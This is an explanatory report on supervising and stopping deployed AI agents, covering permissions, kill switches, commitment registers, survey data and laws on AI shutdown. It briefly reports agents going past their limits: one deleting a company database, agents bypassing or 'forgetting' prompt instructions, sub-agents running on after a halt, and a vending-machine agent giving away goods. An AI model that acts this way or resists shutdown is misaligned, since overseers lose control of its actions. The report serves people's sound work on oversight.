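# Supervising and shutting down deployed AI agents: what organisations need before granting autonomy

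## Agents, supervision and shutdown explained

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools such as email, code or payment systems. Businesses use agents to fix software, answer customers, sort IT requests and buy goods, often without a person approving each step. Definitions differ in borderline cases. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), says there is no consensus on what the term means. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as any AI system with tools that let it take actions.

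Supervising an agent means watching what it does and knowing when to step in. Shutting it down means halting it on purpose. The organisation also needs to keep track of commitments the agent has made to people outside it, such as orders and offers, because these stay in force after the agent stops.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains the mechanism in Codex, the coding agent he helps build at OpenAI. The agent's software first assembles a prompt, the text the model reads, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer. A single user request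 can set off hundreds of tool calls.

A chatbot without tools only produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a mistake in a chat often remains just text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file, leak a secret or transfer money unintentionally. An agent's errors also carry into later steps, because each result goes into the next prompt. IMDA gives the example of a model that invents an inventory figure early in a supply-chain task, causing later steps to reorder far too much or too little.

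Codex ends every turn with a message such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", but Bolin notes that its main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. Someone who reads only the closing message is relying on the agent's own account of those changes.

Control is possible because the model in the loop never touches a file or a bank account directly. It outputs a request, and other software executes it. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish the action a model selects from the permission the system finally exercises. Between the request and its execution, an organisation can place a log, a spending limit or an approval gate, which makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it acts.

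Such controls cover only the tools they are attached to. In Codex, the sandbox (a restricted area that limits what a command can reach) applies to the command-line tool that OpenAI supplies, but tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. A deployer told that an agent "runs in a sandbox" should therefore ask which tools the sandbox covers. Instructions in the prompt are even weaker controls. IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" them, and recommends blocking forbidden actions in the system itself where possible.

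Agents also differ from older business automation. A rule such as "when stock falls below 40 boxes, order 100" acts on live systems too, but anyone can read it beforehand and know what it will do. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) says that with an agent, the human specifies ends and the system chooses means. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) tests whether a job needs an agent by asking whether the organisation can define success without specifying every step. If the organisation can script every step, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. Otherwise, nobody can list the agent's actions in advance, so watching it while it runs matters much more.

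### An invented example: the purchasing agent

The example used throughout is an invented distributor, with invented figures, that uses an agent to buy its stock. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers' prices, writes to suppliers and places orders. In a ten-hour working day, it places 120 orders averaging $500 each, and 18 of them exceed $1,000. When it is faulty, it can send 10 orders a minute.

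Real agents have bought and sold things with mixed results. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A second trial, with better models and another AI agent acting as "CEO", went much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, and the models are now a year or more old, but the uneven results are still relevant to the distributor. An agent that handles routine purchases well can still fail on an odd one, and good results in one office were a poor guide to results in the next.

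### Deployers, credentials and sub-agents

The distributor is the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work. The provider is whoever built the model or the product, and there are often several. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. IMDA's description of the supply chain also lists platform and tool providers separately. A firm that builds its own agent on someone else's model is both a system provider and a deployer.

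This division puts the deployer in a difficult position. IMDA holds that deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, but Cheong and colleagues observe that an agent's behaviour depends on the model's training, hidden instructions, safety filters and connected tools, most of which the user can neither see nor change. The distributor cannot retrain the model, but it can decide what the agent has access to.

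An agent gets access to a system through credentials (keys, tokens and logins). Revoking a credential ends that access, whatever the model requests afterwards. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity, tied to a person or department that answers for it, with permissions that cover only the task and expire. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Separate identities matter in the purchasing case because, if the agent logs in as the purchasing manager, cutting it off also locks the manager out, and the supplier's records cannot show which of the two placed an order.

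Many deployments involve more than one agent. An orchestrator is an agent that starts and directs others, called sub-agents. The distributor's agent might start one sub-agent per supplier to collect quotes in parallel. The World Economic Forum treats such a group as a single system when deciding what the group may do. It adds that an orchestrator cannot delegate authority it does not hold, so a sub-agent may use only the permissions it shares with the agent that called it. Software does not follow this design rule automatically. IMDA notes that current identity systems, which are mostly designed for one individual per login, have difficulty with agents that create further agents. A sub-agent with its own working credential may keep running after someone has halted the orchestrator.

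### Degrees of autonomy

For a deployer, an agent's autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person approving them first. Autonomy is separate from the range of tools and systems the agent can use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with no one involved but can use only a calculator. It has high autonomy and very little power to do harm. They also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A distributor can require even a highly capable purchasing agent to ask before every order.

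Graded scales of this kind are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these five levels to the distributor.

| Level | Role of the person | What happens in purchasing |
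|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A buyer runs the process and calls on the agent for help, such as a price comparison |
| 2 | Collaborator | Buyer and agent divide the work, and the buyer can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and places orders, asking the buyer for preferences and feedback along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent buys alone and waits for consent only in set cases, such as orders above $1,000 |
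| 5 | Observer | The agent buys continuously; the buyer can read the logs and switch it off |

Many organisations start with "the agent proposes, a person approves". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes this as an approval gate, where each proposed step waits in a queue for a reviewer to approve, reject or change it before the agent acts. At the other extreme, the agent runs continuously unless someone overrides it. In IMDA's version of this, people audit the agent's actions afterwards.

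Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. The Cloud Security Alliance uses Level 1 for agents that need human approval for every action, and IMDA has four degrees where Feng and colleagues have five. The same term can also refer to different parties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of these scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant" and another in which the user is. A vendor's claim that its product is "level 3" is of little use to a deployer without the name of the scale, and a list of the actions the agent may take alone is more useful than the level or the scale.

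Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gave it more autonomy as they gained experience, according to Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, users did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

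That seems a fair reading for programmers, but it is less certain to apply to a purchasing agent. The data come from one company's product, and a programmer who interrupts a coding agent is usually at the screen, while the distributor's agent may work all afternoon unattended. Mistakes in code are also often easy to undo. Across a broader sample of agent actions, about half of them in software engineering, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action was an email to a customer, and writing to outsiders is a large part of a purchasing agent's job.

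### Noticing, halting and knowing what is owed

At Level 5 the person has only logs and an off-switch. Feng and colleagues remark that the logs have to be good enough to reveal when to use the switch. Supervision is how people find out that something is wrong. A written supervision plan covers who watches the agent, what it may do alone, what triggers intervention and who may stop it. The plan also gives each agent a named owner, the one person answerable for it. But noticing a problem doesn't stop the agent. A clerk who spots duplicate orders in the log but has no power to cut the agent off has to find someone who does, and the agent keeps ordering in the meantime.

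A stop is any deliberate halt, from pausing one task to shutting down every copy of the agent. "Kill switch" is the popular name for the mechanism that does this. Stops need to be fast because agents can act faster than people can review (one deleted a company's database in nine seconds). The useful measure is time to stop, which runs from the first wrong action to the last. It includes the time people take to detect the fault and decide to halt the agent, and the time the halt takes to work. A stop should also leave the systems the agent was working on in a safe state, with no half-finished action that causes harm. For example, if the purchasing agent has sent an order but has not yet recorded it in the stock system, whoever takes over will see a shortage and order the same goods again.

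Even a fast, clean stop prevents only what the agent has not yet done. Cheong and colleagues stress that agents send confirmations, place holds and make statements that other people then rely on. A commitment here means any order, offer, promise, payment or statement by an agent that others may hold the organisation to. IMDA similarly notes that a database change may be simple to undo until it leads to a contract or a sale. For example, if an agent has ordered goods and the supplier has loaded them onto a lorry, switching off the agent does not cancel the order.

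For this, the organisation needs a commitment register, a running record of each commitment with its value, the authority behind it and its current status. Activity logs are a poor substitute because they may show that the agent called the ordering system at 2.14 pm but not whether the supplier accepted, whether the agent had authority to spend that much, or whether anyone has since cancelled. The register also matters after a false alarm, because someone still has to receive and pay for the morning's good orders. Some commitments never pass through the ordering system. If the agent has told a supplier by email that the distributor will take the same quantity next month, the only record may be that email in the supplier's inbox.

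## How many organisations lack these controls

Surveys from the past year suggest that many organisations have deployed agents without a supervision plan, and that few have a shutdown process they test regularly. In one survey, about a third of executives said their company had no formal plan for supervising agents. The share of respondents classed as unprepared to stop an agent varies much more between surveys, from 35% to 79%, mainly because their questions differed. Most of the surveys' sponsors also sell products or services that address the shortcomings they measured.

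### Supervision plans

The one-third figure comes from a survey by WRITER, which sells a platform for building AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, they surveyed 1,200 executives and 1,200 other employees in the US, the UK and several other European countries. The companies had at least 100 employees, and the executives' companies all permitted generative AI tools. Among the executives, 36% said their company had no formal plan for supervising agents. *UK firms race ahead on AI, but controls lag behind* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as a "formal, documented plan". On that wording, the 36% includes companies where someone supervises the agents without a written plan.

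WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that "36% of companies" have no plan, but it surveyed executives, who may not know what another department has written down. In the same survey, 97% of executives said their company had deployed agents in the past year. If both figures are right, at least 33% of the executives worked at companies that had agents and no plan, because at most 3% worked at companies without agents.

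Deloitte, a consultancy, used a stricter standard. Its survey, published in January 2026, covered 3,235 IT and business leaders in 24 countries, all directly involved in their organisation's AI programme. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance are clear boundaries between what an agent decides alone and what needs approval, real-time monitoring that flags anomalies, and audit trails of everything an agent did. The two results don't conflict, because an organisation with a written plan but no live monitoring could meet WRITER's standard and fail Deloitte's. Deloitte's examples don't include a way to stop the agent, so some of the 21% may not have one.

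A survey of more than 1,000 US in-house legal practitioners had similar results, according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The survey was by Icertis, which sells contract management software. About 23% of respondents said their team had a comprehensive, documented policy on agents, and 34% thought their general AI policy covered agents adequately. But most respondents used AI mainly as an assistant, and only about one in four said it occasionally handled tasks on its own, so some of the teams without a policy may have had little to supervise.

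ISACA (2026), a professional association whose field includes IT audit and security, polled more than 3,400 professionals about how people oversee AI in practice at their organisations. Of the respondents, 36% said people approved most AI-generated actions before execution, 26% said people reviewed selected decisions afterwards, and 11% said people stepped in only when alerted to a possible problem. One in five did not know how people oversaw AI decisions. The same proportion did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, which naming an owner is supposed to settle.

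Approval rules can also be looser than security leaders want. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 security leaders that the survey platform Gather ran for the company NewCore in November 2026. Gather asked each leader what agents could do without human sign-off and, a few minutes later, what should need it. Half named at least one action in both answers, which means they thought their agents were already doing something without sign-off that should require it. At more than a quarter of the companies, agents did most of their work without sign-off.

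### Stopping an agent

In a survey, WRITER asked executives whether they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage. According to its press release, 35% "aren't very confident" that they could. Depending on the answer options, that group may include people who were fairly confident. In its own article on the survey, WRITER makes the much stronger claim that the same 35% "couldn't immediately" stop a rogue agent.

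The download page for the full report gives a third version. WRITER's *The invisible crisis in enterprise AI* (2026) puts the share of executives who "can't stop" a rogue agent at 23%, without giving the question's wording. These executives could be the least confident members of the 35%, or the figure could come from a separate question. It could also be a mistake, since the page gives the same figure for companies that see a significant return from agents. Unlike the press release, the page lists Australia among the countries surveyed and leaves out Ireland and Benelux. It also says 61% of chief executives fear for their jobs, while the press release says 64%. The 35% is safer to quote, as long as the words "not very confident" are included.

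ISACA asked respondents how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, and 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Even an hour would be slow for some agents. The distributor's purchasing agent, sending 10 faulty orders a minute at $500 each, would order $300,000 of goods in that time. But the question covered AI systems in general, so some respondents may have been thinking of a chatbot or a forecasting tool.

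In ISACA's full results, 39% of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems. Only 12% had a documented process that they tested regularly, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* puts the share with any shutdown process at 20%, a figure missing from ISACA's press releases. If the 20% figure is right, most organisations that have a process also test it regularly, and the larger problem is that so few have one.

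ISACA also published separate results for 681 respondents in Europe, whom it polled between 6 and 22 February 2026. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, and 21% said they could do it within half an hour. Some of those who did not know may work for organisations that can halt a system in a minute, so the results don't establish ISACA's suggestion that at most organisations a faulty AI system could run unchecked for more than half an hour.

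Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data, surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025 for its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). Nearly all worked at organisations with 1,000 or more employees. Of the organisations surveyed, 60% had no kill switch, which Kiteworks explains as being unable to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly. More organisations could watch an agent than stop it, with 59% keeping a human in the loop and 58% monitoring continuously. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% had no kill switch, compared with 46% of technology companies.

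A second Kiteworks survey, with 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026, is harder to use because its figures for kill switches are reported inconsistently. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026) states in one part that 30% of organisations have deployed a kill switch, and in another that 21% have and the remaining 79% have "no automated mechanism" for terminating an agent. According to a note, the 30% have a formal, documented ability to terminate agents on demand, and Kiteworks measured automated termination separately. That would explain the difference, but the report's conclusion describes the 79% as having no kill switch of any kind.

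Kiteworks also says that 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested their means of terminating an agent. If 70% of all respondents have no kill switch, many of the other 77% cannot have tested one either. They may have picked an answer such as "not applicable".

Kiteworks concludes from the two surveys that the kill-switch gap widened from 60% to 79%. By the same comparison, the share of organisations with human review would have fallen from 59% to 30% in about half a year. It seems far more likely that the questions or the respondents changed than that companies adding agents dropped human review on that scale. The later survey asked specifically about review of "high-risk" actions, and half of its respondents were in the EU or the UK.

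Two in three of the leaders Gather surveyed for NewCore could not cut off an agent in a single step. Zorz attributes this largely to logins. At most of the companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for, and most companies used three or more sign-in methods at once. To stop an agent there, someone has to find and close every login it uses without locking out the employee who shares them.

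A single-step way to shut down agents was almost three times as common at companies where every agent had a named owner. Zorz points out that the survey doesn't show which came first. A well-run security team might simply do both. NewCore's chief executive suggests a plausible link. If an agent's identity record names its owner, staff can use that record both to find whom to call and to revoke the agent's access.

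### Why the figures range so widely

These results differ mainly in what they measure, as the table shows.

| What the question was about | Survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in stopping a rogue agent | WRITER, executives | 35% not very confident |
| Knowledge of how long a halt would take | ISACA, audit and security staff | 56% do not know |
| A way to terminate an agent quickly | Kiteworks, late 2025 | 60% lack it |
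| Cutting off an agent's access in one move | Gather for NewCore, as Zorz reports | Two in three cannot |
| An automated way to terminate an agent | Kiteworks, 2026 | 79% lack it |
| A documented shutdown process, tested regularly | ISACA | 12% have it |

One company could give a different answer to each question. Suppose the distributor's managing director is very confident that someone could stop the purchasing agent, and she is right. The auditor has never seen it done and doesn't know how long it would take. No software halts the agent automatically when it misbehaves. To stop it, an IT technician has to revoke its access to the ordering system, the email account and the supplier portals one at a time, which takes 20 minutes. The distributor would count as prepared in WRITER's survey and as unprepared in NewCore's. In ISACA's, its result would depend on whether the auditor or the technician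 answered.

The technician's answer is the most useful of these because it describes a time and a procedure. An executive's confidence is weaker evidence. In Gather's survey, most of the most confident leaders were sure they could list every agent running at their company. Six in ten of those people had found an agent in the past year that security had not approved or did not know about. Nobody can deliberately stop an agent they don't know exists, so executives who are confident they can stop agents may be thinking only of the ones they know about.

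An organisation may be able to stop an agent even if the respondent answered "don't know". But if the person handling an incident doesn't know how to halt the agent, it keeps working while they find out. The answer matters less if it came from an auditor and the person on call knows how. ISACA's figures don't separate the two cases.

### Sampling error and bias

Even if every survey had asked the same question, the results would vary by chance. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For WRITER's 35% of 1,200 executives, the margin is 2.7 percentage points, which gives a range of about 32% to 38%. For Kiteworks' 60% of 225 leaders, it is 6.4 points, which gives a range of about 54% to 66%.

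Results for single industries are much less reliable. Kiteworks calls government "a generation behind" because 76% of government respondents lacked a kill switch, 81% could not isolate AI from the wider network, and 90% had no technical limit on what agents were authorised to do. Those percentages match 16, 17 and 19 people in a group of about 21, which would give the 76% a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way.

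ISACA's *The AI Reality* reports a margin of error of 2 percentage points for its 2024 poll of 3,270 people. This margin assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of being asked, and that the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Neither is guaranteed in an online poll of professionals who choose to take part. Suppose 25% of companies have no supervision plan, and people at those companies are 1.5 times as likely as others to answer a survey about AI problems. The survey result would then be about 33%. A larger sample would reduce the margin of error but would not bring the result closer to 25%.

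Sponsors can also influence a survey's findings by choosing which questions to ask and which results to publish. WRITER's press release reports the weak controls and then recommends "enterprise-grade governance for AI agents", which WRITER sells. Such surveys are partly marketing. In Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* of the project, a WRITER vice-president praises the research firm for "earning attention, and driving lead velocity", meaning that the surveys bring in sales enquiries. The case study lists more than 100 pieces of media coverage under "Business Results". This doesn't make the answers false, but findings of weak controls help WRITER sell its product more than findings that companies are well prepared would.

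ISACA's interest is less direct because it does not depend on selling kill switches. But it sells AI training and credentials to the professionals it polls, and it promotes these in its press releases about the poll. The sponsors agree that controls are lacking, but they all gain from that finding, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among disinterested researchers would be.

Surveys could also overstate how many organisations have working controls, because respondents may report controls that exist only in a policy or that failed the last time someone tried them. In the 2026 Kiteworks survey, 49% of respondents could not name their organisation's log management platform without asking a colleague. People who don't know which system holds the logs may not know whether the kill switch works either. Kiteworks also found that 33% of organisations forwarded AI access logs to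 a central platform, while only 29% generated any such logs. It acknowledges that this is logically inconsistent and suggests that some people answered according to policy or intent.

### Records of commitments

None of these figures shows how many organisations keep a register of what their agents have ordered, offered or promised. The closest evidence comes from the Icertis survey, in which about 39% of lawyers were confident that they could see their agents' actions in real time. An equal share expected to catch a problem only after it had happened, which may be too late if the agent has made a commitment. Another 8% said an AI action could go unnoticed for days or weeks.

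Even a live view of an agent's actions cannot replace a commitment register, which would have to draw on several systems, such as email, ordering and payments. Only 17% of the lawyers said their AI tools both sent data to other business systems and received it from them.

Other surveys covered records kept for different purposes. In ISACA's poll, 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. In the 2026 Kiteworks survey, half of the organisations could not produce, within one business day, a complete record of the data an AI system had accessed. That record would help after a data leak by showing which files an agent had read, but it might not show what the agent had promised anyone. It remains unknown how many organisations can list their agents' open commitments. Researchers could find out by asking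 organisations whether they could produce, that day, a list of every unfulfilled order and offer their agents had made, with the value of each.

### What the surveys jointly support

The surveys suggest that a large share of organisations that use AI either lack a quick way to stop an agent or employ security and audit staff who cannot say how long a stop would take. Regular testing of the shutdown process looks uncommon, even if ISACA's 12% figure is wrong by a wide margin.

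The evidence on supervision plans is weaker because it comes mainly from one direct question to executives. It shows that lacking a plan is common, but it doesn't establish that the share is 36%. The surveys also don't show whether things are getting better or worse, because Kiteworks' two surveys aren't comparable. They provide little evidence about small companies, since WRITER surveyed none with fewer than 100 employees and only 2% of respondents to Kiteworks' later survey worked at organisations with fewer than 1,000. A company the size of the distributor would learn much more from a timed test of its own shutdown procedure than from any of these percentages.

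## What laws and official guidance require

Few organisations yet have a specific legal duty to supervise their AI agents or be able to stop them. The EU's AI Act will impose both duties from December 2027, but only for uses it classes as high-risk. Most other AI laws with rules on stopping AI systems apply mainly to companies that build AI or offer it to the public. Financial firms are the main exception, because binding rules on automated trading already cover software that sends orders without a person approving each one.

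### How a deployer can find its duties

The AI Act regulates "AI systems" and does not define an agent, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system. The rules that apply depend on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, so deployers of two agents built on the same model can have very different duties.

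Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. A deployer can use the same inventory to check in which countries the agent acts or affects people, and whether any of its uses appear on a high-risk list. It can also help the deployer check whether it has changed the product enough to count as its provider, and whether an industry regulator has its own rules on automated decisions or orders.

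The table shows how four common types of agent fare under EU law, based on their classification.

| Type of agent | Typical actions | Position under the AI Act | Other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Screens CVs, ranks candidates | High-risk | Data protection rules on automated decisions |
| Finance and accounting | Checks invoices, triggers payments | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness | Data protection; investment rules if it gives investment advice |
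| Customer service | Answers queries, issues refunds | Transparency duties; high-risk if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions | Data protection |
| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | Transparency duties | Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |

The distributor's purchasing agent is closest to the finance type. It buys goods from companies and decides nothing about anyone's job, credit or schooling, so it is almost certainly not high-risk. In that case, the AI Act requires little of the distributor. The company must take steps to improve its staff's understanding of AI, but a July 2026 EU regulation amending the Act makes clear that it need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. According to the law firm Steptoe, transparency duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026. One requires the agent's provider to make sure people dealing with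 the agent know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

### Which agents count as high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways for a system to be high-risk under the AI Act. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as some medical devices. Or its use may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education and critical infrastructure. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

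Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, contracts and advertising. If a provider presents a general-purpose agent as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the sales material showed the agent sorting CVs.

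According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the European Commission's guidelines treat human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems, so adding an approval gate does not take an agent out of the high-risk category. Splitting the work among several linked agents does not avoid the category either. Another law firm, Freshfields, reports that the Commission would assess the agents as a whole, leaving out only separable parts that do purely procedural or preparatory work. The EU AI Act lets a provider declare that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption is not available for systems that profile people, so it does not cover most agents that rank job applicants.

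A deployer can also legally become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the distributor asks a general-purpose agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs. If the agent's provider advertised it for any office task, the agent was probably high-risk already, and the distributor is the deployer of a high-risk system. If the provider clearly ruled out recruitment, the distributor may have taken on the provider's duties, including those on design and documentation. It might also get no help from the original provider, because the European Union's amended rules don't require a provider that has clearly prohibited high-risk uses to hand over its documentation.

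### The stop button and the duty to suspend use

Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk system must have a stop button, or something equivalent, that halts it in a safe state. The provider must build this in and describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. But Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. If someone halts a recruitment agent after it has sent half of its rejection letters, the deployer has to work out for itself which candidates have been told.

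Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and retain the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

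These duties leave out much of what the surveys found missing. Article 26 sets no specific time limit for a suspension and does not require the deployer to rehearse one. Perez adds that nobody has to confirm that a suspended system has stopped. He also notes that the deployer monitors the system against the provider's instructions and has no independent way to discover risks that those instructions omit.

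The July 2026 amendments postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. For Annex III uses such as recruitment, the articles now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market or in service by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that buys a recruitment agent in mid-2027 might therefore avoid the duties for a while. Relying on this would be unwise, because providers often replace the models in their agents and a new model might count as a significant change.

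### Stopping rules in other AI laws

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including laws, technical standards and company policies, from the US, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping AI systems.

| Law | What it requires or allows | What it can mean for a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Stop function in high-risk systems; suspension of use; withdrawal or recall from the market | Suspend use and notify |
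| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Government agencies may request an emergency shutdown | Comply unless there is good cause not to |
| Korea, Framework Act on AI | After an investigation, the minister may order a business to end a breach of its safety duties | May have to stop a service that uses AI |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident; authorities may require suspension | Record and report the incident, and help fix it |
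| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers must stop generating illegal content; regulators may suspend a service | May lose a service it relies on |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers must limit or stop a service that has a major security threat | May lose a service it relies on |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Providers must revoke the licence of a customer that disables required labelling of AI content | Stop using the system once the licence ends |

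Only the EU Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it.

Korea's emergency shutdown provision looks the most direct. The head of any central government agency may request that companies developing or using the technology shut it down to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function in advance, so a deployer could receive a binding request that it has no quick way to carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government with no dedicated body in charge.

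None of the forty instruments fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Coordination matters because different companies often control the model, the agent's program and the tools it uses. If the model's provider cuts it off, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. No law in force specifies who should act first. Perez found only a partial rule on preservation, in China's 2026 measures, which require providers to store the relevant records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat. No instrument specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need.

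Perez doesn't claim to cover every country, and he left out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. His count is good evidence that there is little AI-specific law on stopping, but a deployer in a regulated industry may still have strict duties under older rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US has no federal law requiring companies to be able to stop an AI system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but Perez notes that neither gives anyone the power to interrupt a model. From January 2027, Colorado will give consumers the right to request human review of certain adverse decisions, where commercially reasonable. This may require a deployer to revisit a decision, but not to halt the agent.

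Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. As of early October, Perez lists it as referred to a House subcommittee and not enacted. It will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after a serious incident, such as unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Interference with a lawful shutdown instruction would also count as a serious incident. A company under such an order would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Violating the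 order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill would not cover the distributor. It applies only to companies that offer an AI system to others and, with their affiliates, earn at least $500 million a year from it. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. But an order against the company behind the agent's model could stop the agent without warning.

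In a similar case in June 2026, Perez recounts, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been public for three days and did not return worldwide until 1 July. A purchasing agent that depended on it would have stopped working for nearly three weeks unless its deployer had another model ready.

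### Older rules for automated trading

Software has been sending orders to financial markets without human approval for decades, and the rules for it are much more specific than the AI Act's. In the EU, Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they connect to. They must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order.

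Compliance staff must either have access to this "kill functionality" or be able to contact, at all times, someone who does. The regulation also requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must have arrangements for managing the orders and positions it leaves open.

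The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. It requires controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders outside set price or size ranges, and apparent duplicates, but it does not mention a kill switch. In general, the firm must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

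Neither rule binds the distributor, but much of their content would suit its purchasing agent:

- **A single stop for every system.** One command should end the agent's access to the ordering system, email and supplier portals together.
- **Traceable orders.** Each order should show which agent or sub-agent placed it.
- **Limits outside the agent.** The ordering or payment system should enforce spending and volume limits.
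- **A reachable person.** Whoever monitors the agent should be able to use the stop or contact someone who can.

The limits could be more useful than the stop command. The agent normally places 12 orders an hour. A cap of 30 an hour would leave room for busy periods, but a faulty agent would reach it within three minutes. The cap would limit its spending in that hour to about $15,000, instead of $300,000.

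Cancelling orders is harder to carry over from exchanges to suppliers. Exchanges have a standard message for cancelling an order, which works until a trade takes place. A supplier who has received an order by email may have no such system, and contract law may already hold the distributor to the purchase. Price and size limits also miss errors that look normal, such as an ordinary-sized order for the wrong product.

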